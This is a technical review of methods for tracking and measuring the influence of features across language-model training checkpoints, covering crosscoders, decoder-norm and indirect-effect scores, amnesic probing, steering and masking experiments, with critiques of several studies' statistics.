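The same entry number can refer to different features in separately trained dictionaries. Entry 500, for example, might respond to plural nouns at one checkpoint and to newlines at another. This makes it hard to compare the effects of ablating a feature at different checkpoints.

### Matching entries between separate dictionaries

One solution is to train a dictionary on each checkpoint and match similar entries across checkpoints. *sparse features through time*, a forum project on Pythia-70M, reports that this works. But similar entries may not have the same effect when ablated.

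In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested this in two image models, changing only the autoencoder's random seed. Li paired the entries of two dictionaries so that their directions agreed as closely as possible overall, ablated each member of a pair separately, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, and none passed when Li shuffled the pairs.

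Pairs can fail even if their directions agree, because the two entries may be active on different parts of the input. Take the squared difference between what the two entries add to the layer, divided by the squared size of what the first one adds. This equals

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the two directions, $\rho$ the cosine between their strengths across inputs, and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths. With nearly identical directions ($c=0.95$) and equal overall strengths ($r=1$), but only partly overlapping activity ($\rho=0.7$), the result is 0.67, far above Li's limit of 0.25. Matching is probably even harder between checkpoints, where the model changes as well as the dictionary.

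### One decoder vector per checkpoint

A crosscoder avoids matching by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints together. The researcher runs the same text through every checkpoint. If $x_c$ is the activation at checkpoint $c$, entry $i$ has a single strength

$$f_i = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_c w_i^c\cdot x_c + b_i\Big)$$

where $w_i^c$ is a learned encoder vector for that checkpoint. The crosscoder then reconstructs each checkpoint's activation with a separate set of decoder vectors $v_i^c$:

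$$\hat x_c = \sum_i f_i\,v_i^c + b^c$$

The index and the strength are the same for all checkpoints, but the decoder vector can turn, grow or shrink. This makes it possible to follow a feature even if the model moves it to a different direction. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L = \sum_c \|x_c-\hat x_c\|^2 + \lambda\sum_c\sum_i f_i\,\|v_i^c\|$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises active entries in proportion to the length of their decoder vectors. If an entry doesn't help to reconstruct an early checkpoint, shrinking its decoder vector for that checkpoint towards zero reduces the loss. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses the same property to follow features while a model learns a sequence of tasks.

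Sharing the strength complicates ablation, though. Removing entry $i$ at checkpoint $c$ means subtracting $f_i v_i^c$, and $f_i$ depends on the activations of all the checkpoints. Suppose only the late model has a general feature for plural nouns. The entry for that feature will still be active on plural nouns at the early checkpoint, where its decoder vector may capture something else those words share, such as a final *-s*. Ablating the entry can then change the early model's output even though that model lacks the general feature.

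### Decoder length and influence

The simplest way to assign an entry to a checkpoint is by the relative decoder norm, which compares the lengths of its vectors:

$$\text{RelDec}_i = \frac{\|v_i^{c_2}\|}{\|v_i^{c_1}\|+\|v_i^{c_2}\|}$$

A value near 0 means the entry is mainly present at checkpoint $c_1$, and a value near 1 means it is mainly present at $c_2$. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) extends the measure to any number of models and treats equal shares as equal use.

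However, length measures how much the entry adds to the activation, not how much later layers respond to it. If $g_c$ is the gradient of the output measure with respect to the activation, removing the entry has an effect of approximately

$$\Delta_i^c \approx f_i\,(g_c\cdot v_i^c) = f_i\,\|g_c\|\,\|v_i^c\|\cos\theta_c$$

where $\theta_c$ is the angle between the decoder vector and the gradient. Suppose the vector grows from length 1 to length 3 while the cosine falls from 0.8 to 0.1. With the other factors fixed, the relative decoder norm is 0.75, so the entry seems to belong to the later checkpoint, although its effect has dropped from 0.8 to 0.3.

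The length of a feature's decoder vector also depends on what else is in the activation. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, rescaled activations to the same average length at every checkpoint. In one GPT-2 model, information about word position dominated the activations at the start of training, which made the decoder vectors of all other features present at that point look shorter.

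The length of a feature's decoder vector is a better guide to its influence when no later layers intervene. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) fits a crosscoder to the rows of the unembedding matrix, which produce the logits directly. For a given final activation, the length of a decoder vector in this crosscoder determines how far the feature moves the logits of its tokens.

### Subject–verb agreement in three models

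Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders on models with about a billion parameters, and measured features' influence as well as length. They used the output of the middle layer because earlier work had found more abstract grammatical information there than in the first or last layers. They chose checkpoints by looking for jumps in accuracy on grammar tests and changes in how similar activations were between checkpoints. They trained crosscoders on pairs of checkpoints and on the last three in each row below.

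| Model | Layer | Checkpoints (training tokens) | Loss added by reconstruction, last three (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 8 of 16 | 128M, 1B, 4B, 286B | 0.03, 0.16, 0.54 |
| OLMo-1B | 8 of 16 | 2B, 4B, 33B, 3T | 0.12, 0.18, 0.43 |
| BLOOM-1B | 12 of 24 | 550M, 6B, 55B, 341B | 0.13, 0.20, 0.22 |

The last column shows how much worse each model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. In Pythia and OLMo, the dictionary misses more of what the final checkpoint uses than of what earlier checkpoints use. Therefore, features that matter late in training are more likely to be missing from the comparison.

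The main task was English subject–verb agreement, tested with 3,577 prompts from BLiMP, a collection of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For example, the model should give "have" a higher probability than "has" after "The octopi". In harder prompts, another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "The granddaughters of every customer".

At each checkpoint, Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effect of setting each entry's strength to zero, using integrated gradients with ten points. From these estimates, $\hat\Delta_i^c$, they calculated each entry's relative indirect effect:

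$$\text{RelIE}_i^c = \frac{|\hat\Delta_i^c|}{\sum_{c'}|\hat\Delta_i^{c'}|}$$

An entry that mattered equally at three checkpoints would score one third at each.

### From word endings to plural nouns

Bayazit and colleagues took the ten entries with the largest effects at each checkpoint and described them by the texts that activated them most. The annotators didn't see the relative effects. These are some of the results for Pythia:

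| What activates the entry | 1B | 4B | 286B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words ending in *-ans* | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

They conclude that the model first relies on detectors for particular words and word endings, and later on more general grammatical features. For example, words ending in *-ans* or *-ists* are often plural nouns for people, so detecting the ending helps the model choose a plural verb before it has a general feature for plurals.

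The full list for Pythia shows a less clear pattern. Of the nine features listed for the final checkpoint, three detect plural technical nouns, nouns formed from verbs, and prepositions, respectively. Three others detect names, two detect newlines, and one has no description. Features for regular plural nouns were already listed at 4 billion tokens. The shift away from word endings is fairly clear between 1 and 4 billion tokens, but the features that gained influence after that were mixed.

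Influence kept shifting between entries after accuracy levelled off. Among the 100 entries with the largest effects, many mattered at both 4 and 286 billion tokens, but many others mattered mainly at one of them. Accuracy stayed above 90% between those two checkpoints, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed these changes.

### Different histories with the same score

The relative indirect effect ignores both the overall size of an entry's effects and their sign.

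| Effects at three checkpoints | Relative indirect effect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | An important feature lost half its effect |
| 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | The feature never mattered much |
| 0.8, −0.4, −0.4 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | The feature helped at first and later did harm |
| 0.4, 0, −0.4 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | The feature gradually went from helping to doing harm |

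Selecting entries with large effects makes the second case less likely, but not the other two. Bayazit and colleagues found some entries with scores near (0.5, 0, 0.5) and counted them as shared between the first and last of three checkpoints. Such a feature may have lost its influence and regained it, or its effect may have changed sign in between. They plot signed effects for the five highest and five lowest entries at two of the Pythia checkpoints, so this information is available for some entries. Reporting signed effects beside the relative ones would show which of these happened for every entry.

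Bayazit and colleagues set average effects below 0.1 to zero, which adds some uncertainty. If they did this separately at each checkpoint, effects of 0.09 and 0.11 would give scores of 0 and 1 instead of 0.45 and 0.55. But some published scores are as low as 0.01, which would then require total effects of more than 6, implausibly large for one entry. So they may have used the 0.1 cut-off only to decide which entries to keep.

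### Direct ablations as a check

For Pythia and OLMo, Bayazit and colleagues also ablated the ten most influential entries one at a time, on each of four kinds of agreement prompt and for each pair of checkpoints. They divided the size of each effect at the later checkpoint by its size at the earlier one, and compared the ranking of these ratios with the ranking by each score.

| Average rank correlation with direct ablation | Pythia-1B | OLMo-1B |
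|---|---|---|
| Relative decoder norm | 0.787 | 0.843 |
| Relative indirect effect | 0.945 | 0.952 |

The definition of the relative indirect effect favors a high rank correlation with the direct ratio. If the direct ratio is $r$ and the gradient estimates are exact, the relative indirect effect is $r/(1+r)$, which always rises with $r$, so the rank correlation would be exactly 1. The high correlations therefore show that integrated gradients ranked these entries well, but can't show whether a relative score is a good way to describe influence.

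The results for the relative decoder norm are more informative, because decoder lengths don't have to agree with ablation effects. On average they agreed fairly well, and between 4 and 33 billion tokens in OLMo, the decoder norm correlated slightly better with ablation effects than the gradient-based relative indirect effect did (0.941 against 0.915). Its lowest correlation was only 0.316, against 0.934 for the relative indirect effect, on one kind of prompt between 128 million and 1 billion tokens in Pythia. The test included only entries with a large estimated effect on the task, so these correlations don't cover entries with long decoder vectors but no influence on the task.

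Bayazit and colleagues list several other limitations. Their conclusions depend on which checkpoints they compared, and entries from very early checkpoints are hard to interpret. The descriptions are partly subjective, and people can easily read human concepts into them. The prompts cover a small part of grammar, and gradient estimates don't guarantee a causal effect. Training a crosscoder on three checkpoints took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU, and they expect difficulties with models above 7 billion parameters.

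### Features shared between languages

Bayazit and colleagues tested whether BLOOM came to rely on the same entries for different languages. They found the ten most influential entries for agreement in each of six languages (English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and Hindi) and counted how many each pair of languages shared. For number agreement, overlap between the four Latin-script languages was moderate after 6 billion tokens, slightly lower after 55 billion, and clearly higher after 341 billion. Accuracy was similar at the last two checkpoints.

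Hindi and Arabic overlapped less with the other languages. Most of the features Hindi shared with other languages detected punctuation and brackets. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that a shared script and simple, predictable agreement rules make sharing easier. In Hindi, the verb can agree with the subject or the object depending on its aspect, and the influential features for Hindi carried more information about aspect and objects.

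They interpret the overall pattern as language-specific features merging into shared ones. The counts support more sharing among the most influential entries, but the descriptions are weaker evidence for merging. On a separate English and French test, an entry for plural nouns in all six languages had 83% of its influence at the earliest of the three checkpoints. Six entries belonged mainly to the last checkpoint. One of these detected punctuation, and the other five had no description. An entry for the English word "that" remained influential throughout. Ablating the shared entries and measuring agreement separately in each language would directly test whether the languages came to depend on them more.

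### Thirty-two checkpoints and two phases

Ge and colleagues used many more checkpoints (32) and tracked features in Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B by the length of their decoder vectors. Some features were present in the untrained model, dipped around step 128, recovered, and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. At that point, many decoder vectors turned until they were nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions, then turned more slowly. A direction fitted at the end of training would therefore capture very little of the same feature before step 1,000.

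Ge and colleagues checked whether decoder length is a sensible measure by training probes to predict from each checkpoint's activations whether a feature was active, then comparing the probes' errors with these lengths. This tests whether the information is easy to read from the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

They used ablations to address that question. For several tasks, they estimated each feature's effect with integrated gradients and ranked the features by their average estimated effect across all 32 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they then removed the highest-ranked features together, or kept only those and removed the rest. For subject–verb agreement, removing a few dozen of the 98,304 features disrupted the task throughout training, and keeping only a few dozen restored it. The same number of random features had much less effect in the one variant they checked.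 In indirect object identification, removing the top features severely impaired performance, but keeping only those didn't restore it.

Using one fixed set of features was a good choice because the feature that contributed most changed between checkpoints. In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", the largest contributor alternated among three features that mark the phrase after the subject or the end of that phrase.

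Ge and colleagues divide training into two phases. In a statistical learning phase, the model's predictions quickly come to match how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur, and the loss approaches the lowest value possible with that knowledge alone. In the feature learning phase that follows, new features form and reduce the loss further. As evidence for the change, they estimate how much of a dimension each feature has to itself:

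$$D_i = \frac{\|v_i\|^2}{\sum_j(\hat v_i\cdot v_j)^2}$$

where $\hat v_i$ is $v_i$ rescaled to length one. A feature perpendicular to all others scores 1, and two equally long features in the same direction score ½ each. In Pythia-160M, the total first fell and then rose to about 70% of the number of dimensions available. Ge and colleagues take this to mean that the model compressed its initial features to make room for new ones. The two phases describe when features form, which need not be when the model starts to depend on them.

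### When one concept becomes several entries

Even a crosscoder can split one feature across several dictionary entries. Ge and colleagues found three entries that all responded to long repeated passages and helped with copying. Each appeared abruptly, lasted for one stretch of training, and disappeared, and the stretches did not overlap. After step 2,000, almost exactly one entry for this concept was active at any checkpoint, but larger dictionaries had more such entries in total. They describe this splitting as rare and say that it mainly affects features active on a lot of text. It may happen because the feature responds to slightly different inputs as training continues.

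If the researcher ablates each of these entries separately, three features seem to gain and then lose influence. A smaller dictionary might instead show one feature that mattered throughout. To follow the concept, the researcher could group entries whose directions are similar at some point in training and ablate each group together. Ge and colleagues used a cosine similarity above 0.7 to find such entries.

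This could explain some of the turnover that Bayazit and colleagues report. In OLMo, one entry for regular plural nouns had all its influence at the 4-billion-token checkpoint, and another with the same description had all its influence at the 33-billion-token checkpoint. An entry for plural countable objects then had 71% of its influence at the final checkpoint. The model may have replaced one plural feature with another, or the crosscoder may have split a single feature across entries.

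*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) uses a method called SAE-Track, which trains a separate dictionary for each checkpoint, starting from the previous dictionary's weights. An entry therefore tends to keep its index while its direction adjusts. A researcher can add a new checkpoint without retraining the earlier dictionaries, whereas a crosscoder needs the activations of all its checkpoints at once and takes more computation as their number grows. How strongly an entry activates in SAE-Track also depends only on the checkpoint being studied, so a late model can't activate entries in an early one.

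However, nothing in the training objective makes an entry keep its meaning, so it can drift a little at every step and end up tracking something else. For a long series, it makes sense to compare an entry's activity at distant checkpoints as well as neighbouring ones.

### Removing fifty carriers together

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained independent dictionaries at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, in four layers of each model. They matched entries between neighbouring checkpoints by the correlation of their activity over 20,000 token positions, which had to be at least 0.5.

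Stecher and colleagues looked for general features that persist. An entry is general if many narrower entries are active mostly on tokens where it is also active. They call a general entry a carrier if they could follow it through at least four of the six checkpoints after the start of training. They found 51 carriers in the smaller model and 49 in the larger, which together they call the carrier scaffold. In the smaller model, 73% of the carriers were already present at step 1,000.

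Stecher and colleagues then removed all the carriers in every layer at once. For comparison, they removed two other groups of similar size. One consisted of equally general entries that hadn't persisted, and the other of entries that were active as often as the carriers but had no narrower entries nested within them. The table gives the increase in loss over the same model running on intact reconstructions, with 95% confidence intervals.

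| Entries removed together | Pythia-160M (nats) | Pythia-410M (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| General but not persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Nothing nested within them | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

The Pythia-410M result is good evidence that the carriers matter more than the other two groups, but in Pythia-160M the intervals for the first two rows overlap considerably. Stecher and colleagues emphasise that removing the carriers hurt the smaller model 91 times as much as removing the last group, but the denominator of that ratio could easily be zero. In the larger model the ratio is about 2, and removing the last group did more harm than removing the general entries that hadn't persisted.

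They also report that ablating single entries didn't reveal the carriers' importance. The effects of single entries, measured per activation, didn't differ significantly between levels of the hierarchy. But according to their appendix, this test compared carriers at different levels with one another, not with the two control groups. To show that the importance appears only in joint ablation, they would need to compare the joint effect with the sum of the 51 single effects, and do the same for the controls. A joint-only effect is plausible given how much Xu's four retrieval heads overlapped, but the published comparison doesn't establish it.

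Most of the measured effect seems to come from a minority of the 51 carriers. Stecher and colleagues split the carriers by how confidently a language model could label them. Removing the 19 with low-confidence labels, mostly detectors for encoding errors and fragments of characters, raised the loss by 0.91 nats, with a wide interval from 0.06 to 2.55. Removing the other 32, which track things such as connectives and word endings, raised it by 0.001 nats.

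The joint effect of the carriers in Pythia-160M grew over training, apart from a dip at step 120,000. Stecher and colleagues suggest that early training determines which inputs these features respond to, and the rest of training adjusts the features' directions. However, they chose the carriers because the features had lasted, and they don't report how the effects of the control groups changed over the same checkpoints. Part of the rise might occur because the model has more performance to lose as it improves. Future carriers are also hard to identify early. A classifier using activity at step 1,000 ranked a future carrier above another entry about 80% of the time, but only 4 of its top 37 choices became carriers.

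To test how much direction matters, they replaced each carrier's decoder vector in the final model with its vector from step 1,000. The loss rose by 0.96 nats in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M, slightly more than when they removed the carriers. They conclude that the carriers matter mostly because their directions were adjusted after step 1,000. But the loss may have risen partly because the outdated vectors insert false information, a problem Li and Janson call spoofing. Ge and colleagues found that directions turn sharply at around step 1,000, so a vector from that step may represent something different in the final model.

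It is also unclear what replaced the removed entries. Stecher and colleagues describe the replacement as zero in their methods and as an average in their results. The two choices can produce quite different effects.

Dictionaries trained separately at each checkpoint can also fail at some checkpoints. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, the number of active entries fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, although the model's loss on ordinary text kept improving. By the end of training, replacing the layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction did more damage than replacing them with their average. Stecher and colleagues trace the collapse to a change in the activations, which had become concentrated in about 13 dimensions that this kind of dictionary represents badly. The drop in active entries therefore does not by itself show that the model lost features in that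 layer. Training the dictionary on ten times as much data left it with 38 active entries instead of 37.

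## Directions that can be read before they affect the output

Dictionaries and probes show what a model's activations contain, but later layers may not use all of it. A probe can read a property along any direction in the residual stream, but the model's choice between "is" and "are" depends on the last layer's output along a single direction, the difference between those two words' rows in the unembedding matrix. If the activations mark the subject's number along some other direction, a probe can detect it while the model's choice of verb is still no better than a guess. *Learning to Read Out* found such a gap in Pythia-6.9B at step 512. A probe's accuracy and the effect of ablating the same information can therefore change very differently during training.

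### Removing what a probe can read

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned the distinction between readable and used information into a test. They studied BERT, a language model from Google that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear classifier with weights $W$ to predict a property such as part of speech, then projected each activation $h$ onto the vectors that $W$ maps to zero:

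$$h \leftarrow Ph, \qquad WP = 0$$

After one removal, a new classifier may still find the property along other directions, so the removal was repeated until a classifier did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. BERT then predicted words from what was left. Before any removal, its accuracy on visible words was about 94%.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
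|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probe could read where phrases start and end, but removing that information made word prediction slightly better. Across the six properties, probe accuracy and a property's importance had a rank correlation of 0.085. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase-boundary result alone shows that information can be unnecessary for word prediction at the point where a probe reads it.

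The first row is much weaker evidence. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves almost nothing, whichever property is being tested. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties. For two of them, random removal did more damage than removing the property. They then tried mean projection, which removes one direction per class, the one that runs from the average of all other classes to the average of that class. This lowered word accuracy to 79.5% for grammatical relations and 65.4% for fine parts of speech, while removing the same number of random directions left it at about 94%. Elazar and colleagues therefore seem right that BERT uses this information, but their method greatly exaggerated how much BERT relies on it.

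*LEACE* (2023) introduced another precise method, which removes everything a linear classifier could use to detect a feature. In BERT, removing part-of-speech information had its main effect in layer 11, although probes read this information best in earlier layers. Both newer methods are better suited to comparing checkpoints because the number of classes fixes how many directions they remove. The iterative method may remove 100 directions at one checkpoint and 600 at another, and that difference alone could create a trend.

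A probe may rely largely on features the model doesn't use, even if it also picks up some that the model does. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B into dictionary features. Only two of the 16 features most aligned with the probe were also among the 16 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing features that ranked high on both measures flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe and 1% for random features. This comparison favours the first group, because the researchers chose it partly by its estimated effect on the answer. When they chose features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the figures were 12%, 8.5% and 1%.

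### Reading and steering at 48 checkpoints

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun compared how well directions could be read during training with how well steering along them changed the output. The study used six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000. The four families of tasks involved simple contrasts between answers, distracting cues, answers that go against the model's usual predictions, and interference from related but wrong patterns.

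Let $s(x)$ be the logit of the designated answer minus the highest other logit, and $a(x)$ the activation that the probe reads. Xun used three measures:

- Internal readability is the AUROC of a probe $\sigma(w\cdot a(x)+b)$. The AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.
- Behavioural readability is the AUROC of $s(x)$, which shows how well the model's own output separates the same examples.
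- Causal efficacy is the average change in $s$ when Xun adds the probe's direction to the activation, compared with adding random directions of the same length at the same place.

With $\hat w$ for the probe's direction rescaled to length one and $\lambda$ for the strength of the edit, the last measure is

$$e(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[s(x\mid a+\lambda\hat w)-s(x)\big], \qquad z=\frac{e-\mu_{\text{random}}}{\sigma_{\text{random}}}$$

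Here $\mu_{\text{random}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{random}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the random edits' effects.

The probes scored at least 0.990 in every model from step 1,000 onward, but behavioural readability rose much more slowly. In the 12-billion-parameter model, it was 0.524 at step 1,000, 0.662 at step 16,000 and 0.909 at the end of training. Steering had no detectable effect ($z$ between −2 and 2) in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. Four of the other five results were negative, all at steps 1,000 or 2,000. The only clearly positive result, at step 8,000 in the largest model, had disappeared by step 16,000.

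Xun concludes that information becomes readable long before it becomes causal, and that the rest of the network increasingly ignores it.

### What adding a direction can't show

The experiment doesn't support the second half of that conclusion, because Xun added a direction and never removed one. The model's natural reliance on a direction also depends on how strongly the direction is normally active. If that typical strength is $C$ and each unit added along the direction changes the answer score by $k$, then removing the direction changes the score by about $kC$. Xun reports $e(1)/C$, which here equals $k/C$.

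In the largest model, $C$ rose from 0.038 to 2.16 between the first and last checkpoints. With an invented $k$ of 0.002 at both:

| | Step 1,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical strength, $C$ | 0.038 | 2.16 |
| Effect of adding one unit, $k$ | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Xun's ratio, $k/C$ | 5.3% | 0.09% |
| Effect of removing the direction, $kC$ | 0.00008 | 0.0043 |

The effect of removing the direction grows by a factor of 57 while the ratio falls by the same factor, so a falling ratio doesn't mean that the model has stopped using the direction. Xun's ratios at the last checkpoint, 0.07% to 0.11% in the three largest models, are therefore compatible with a growing natural contribution.

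The size of a constant-length edit relative to the direction's typical strength also varies greatly between checkpoints. In the largest model, one unit is about 26 times the typical strength at step 1,000 and less than half of it at the end of training. This may help explain the early negative results. All twelve results from steps 1,000 and 2,000 were below zero, which looks more systematic than noise, but edits this large show little about how the models normally worked.

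Each of the five results outside the threshold is weak evidence. If steering did nothing, about two of 48 would fall outside the threshold by chance, and five or more would do so about 7% of the time if the results were independent.

The measurements in the two largest models were also too imprecise to distinguish a direction with no influence from one with a small influence. The largest effect of a one-unit edit anywhere in the study was 0.016. The typical effect of a random edit, which Xun calls the noise floor, was 0.012 at 2.8 billion parameters, 0.029 at 6.9 billion and 0.033 at 12 billion. Every effect in the two largest models, including the one positive result, was therefore smaller than the noise floor.

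Xun had also preregistered two hypotheses, and both results were indeterminate. The first was that the onset of control shifts with model size. The estimated slope was +0.24 (95% confidence interval −0.60 to +0.87). The second was that progress through a series of milestones shows a consistent trend over training. Three models showed a trend and three didn't, so there was no majority. By the study's own index, 35% of the cases developed backwards. The three-track account is therefore an interpretation of data that did not settle the original questions. Xun supports it with an ordering found in 11 of 11 cases, but those cases were selected because their milestones came in the expected order. A probe that is nearly perfect at the first checkpoint is also very unlikely to come second.

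Xun answers several of these objections. Xun chose the simple edit deliberately because it pushes straight along the direction that the probe reads and is the same in every model. Stronger edits did no better where the simple one had failed. The noise floors are published, and the claims concern steering a model while it runs, not every way of changing it. Xun responds to the concern about the small number of models by noting that the three-track pattern rests on individual results, not on a regression over six sizes. Xun accepts that the single positive result may be noise and that the tasks are narrow.

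These replies support a narrower claim, that a direction that is good for reading may be poor for steering. But applying the same edit at every checkpoint doesn't make its effective strength comparable across them, and a response that stays flat under stronger edits doesn't show what removing the direction would do. A replication on two OLMo-2 models found results in the same direction, but they could count only as weak support under rules fixed in advance.

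A different kind of steering did become more effective during training. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave Pythia models lists that paired names with tasks and asked for one name's task. When a model answered wrongly, they pushed its activation away from the answer it gave and toward the one a probe read, by half the activation's length. In Pythia-1.4B, this corrected 2% of errors early in training and 67% at the end, when a push of the same length in a wrong direction corrected 8%.

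Part of that rise came from better probes. When Ravulapalli and Chadha steered toward the true answer instead, they corrected 9 of 324 errors at step 1,000, 239 of 298 at step 8,000 and 241 of 271 at the end. Most of the model's sensitivity to correct steering had therefore developed by step 8,000, when steering toward the probe's own target corrected only 56 errors. A separate test found no detectable difference between when the probe's accuracy began to rise and when the model's did, although the probe was already above chance at the first checkpoint. Ravulapalli and Chadha acknowledge that these results don't show that the unmodified model uses the direction.

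### Masks that preserve the output

Another way to measure influence is to ask how little of an activation a model needs. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, did this at eight checkpoints of seven models: three Pythia models, OLMo-1B and three models of the BERT type. They took the output of one MLP at a time and decomposed it into directions $v_i$ with strengths $u_i$. A mask then kept a fraction $z_i$ of each, between 0 and 1:

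$$\hat h = b + \sum_i z_i\,u_i\,v_i$$

where $b$ is a constant. They chose the mask by minimising

$$L(z) + 0.001\sum_i z_i$$

The first term measures how badly the masked activation preserves a chosen target, and the second penalises keeping more of the activation than necessary. They tried four targets: the activation itself, the predictions of a trained shortcut from that layer to the output, the model's real output, and the final checkpoint's activation after a learned translation.

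| Target | Share of the candidate budget kept | Change in the output, relative to the loss | Loss of accuracy (points) | Error in the activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 73.0% | 0.009 | 0.37 | 0.215 |
| The shortcut's predictions | 83.4% | 0.014 | 0.47 | 0.270 |
| The model's output | 6.6% | 0.020 | 0.80 | 0.959 |
| The final checkpoint's activation | 28.6% | 0.093 | 2.68 | 1.006 |

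The candidate budget is the number of directions in the decomposition, about half the number of dimensions in the activation. Replacing every activation with the average one would give an error of 1. So the masks that preserved the output discarded nearly all the variation in the activation, yet the model's predictions hardly changed. Measuring only how well a small set of features reconstructs an activation would not reveal this difference.

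The 6.6% and 73.0% figures don't describe equally good results, because the output-preserving masks changed the output about twice as much as the activation-preserving masks did. The same penalty also has a different weight relative to each target's loss. The output-preserving share varied from 0.6% in OLMo-1B to 46.6% in Pythia-70M.

A tiny mask might also work because an MLP only adds to the residual stream, and the model can manage without much of that MLP's contribution. In OLMo-1B, 21% of the output-preserving masks kept no direction at more than half strength, as did 31% in one of the BERT-type models. A nearly empty mask that preserves the output shows that the model can do without most of this MLP's variation, but it doesn't show that a few directions carry an important computation. Comparing each mask with an empty one would distinguish the two cases.

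Bernas and colleagues found that the masks changed the output more at later checkpoints in the Pythia models, but less at later checkpoints in EuroBERT-210M. The Pythia trend could mean that the discarded directions came to matter more, or that the model's predictions became more sensitive to any disturbance. Despite the paper's title, they don't estimate when any concept becomes sufficient. They set no threshold for sufficiency and don't follow individual directions from one checkpoint to the next.

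### Sufficiency and necessity can move apart

Masks test whether what remains is enough, while ablation tests whether the model can do without what was removed. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, measured both sides for single directions. Their models answered questions about real people and works, and sometimes declined when they didn't know the answer. Let $c_0$ be a question about something the model knows, $c_1$ a similar question about something it doesn't, and $Z_0$ and $Z_1$ a direction's natural strengths on the two. If $Y(c,Z)$ is the rate of declining on question $c$ with the direction set to $Z$, then

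$$\text{installation} = \frac{Y(c_0,Z_1)-Y(c_0,Z_0)}{Y(c_1,Z_1)-Y(c_0,Z_0)}, \qquad \text{removal} = \frac{Y(c_1,Z_1)-Y(c_1,Z_0)}{Y(c_1,Z_1)-Y(c_0,Z_0)}$$

In Llama 3.1 8B, installation reproduced 0.89 of the natural difference, but removal eliminated only 0.07 of it. In Gemma 2 2B, installation reproduced 0.27 and removal eliminated 0.61. For a set of 147 agreement features that Marks and colleagues identified in Pythia-70M, both fractions were about 0.95.

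As in activation patching, redundancy and joint dependence can produce such differences, and either can arise during training. If a model learns a backup for a feature, the effect of removing the feature can fall to zero even though the feature is still sufficient on its own. If the model instead comes to require a second feature as well, the first is no longer sufficient but remains necessary. Necessity and sufficiency therefore need to be measured separately over training. Che and Li note that self-repair could also have hidden part of the effect of removal in Llama.

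Che and Li also found that successful steering didn't imply either property. A known method of steering one dictionary feature raised the rate of declining from 33% to 79%, but it pushed the feature far beyond its natural range. When they set the feature to a high value that occurs naturally, the rate rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which they couldn't distinguish from zero.

### A probe that is accurate from the start

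Maruyama and Pace tracked directions for harmful requests through 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, from the untrained model to the finished assistant. They used seven categories of harm, such as violence and financial crime, with 1,000 training prompts for each. Each category's direction was the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones, always in layer 15.

On new prompts from the same collections, these directions scored an AUROC of about 0.9 or higher even near initialisation. The untrained model can't have learned anything about harm, but its random weights give each word its own vector. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a linear reader can detect which words a prompt contains. When Maruyama and Pace had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary, the early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. These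 scores then improved gradually over training, with some abrupt jumps.

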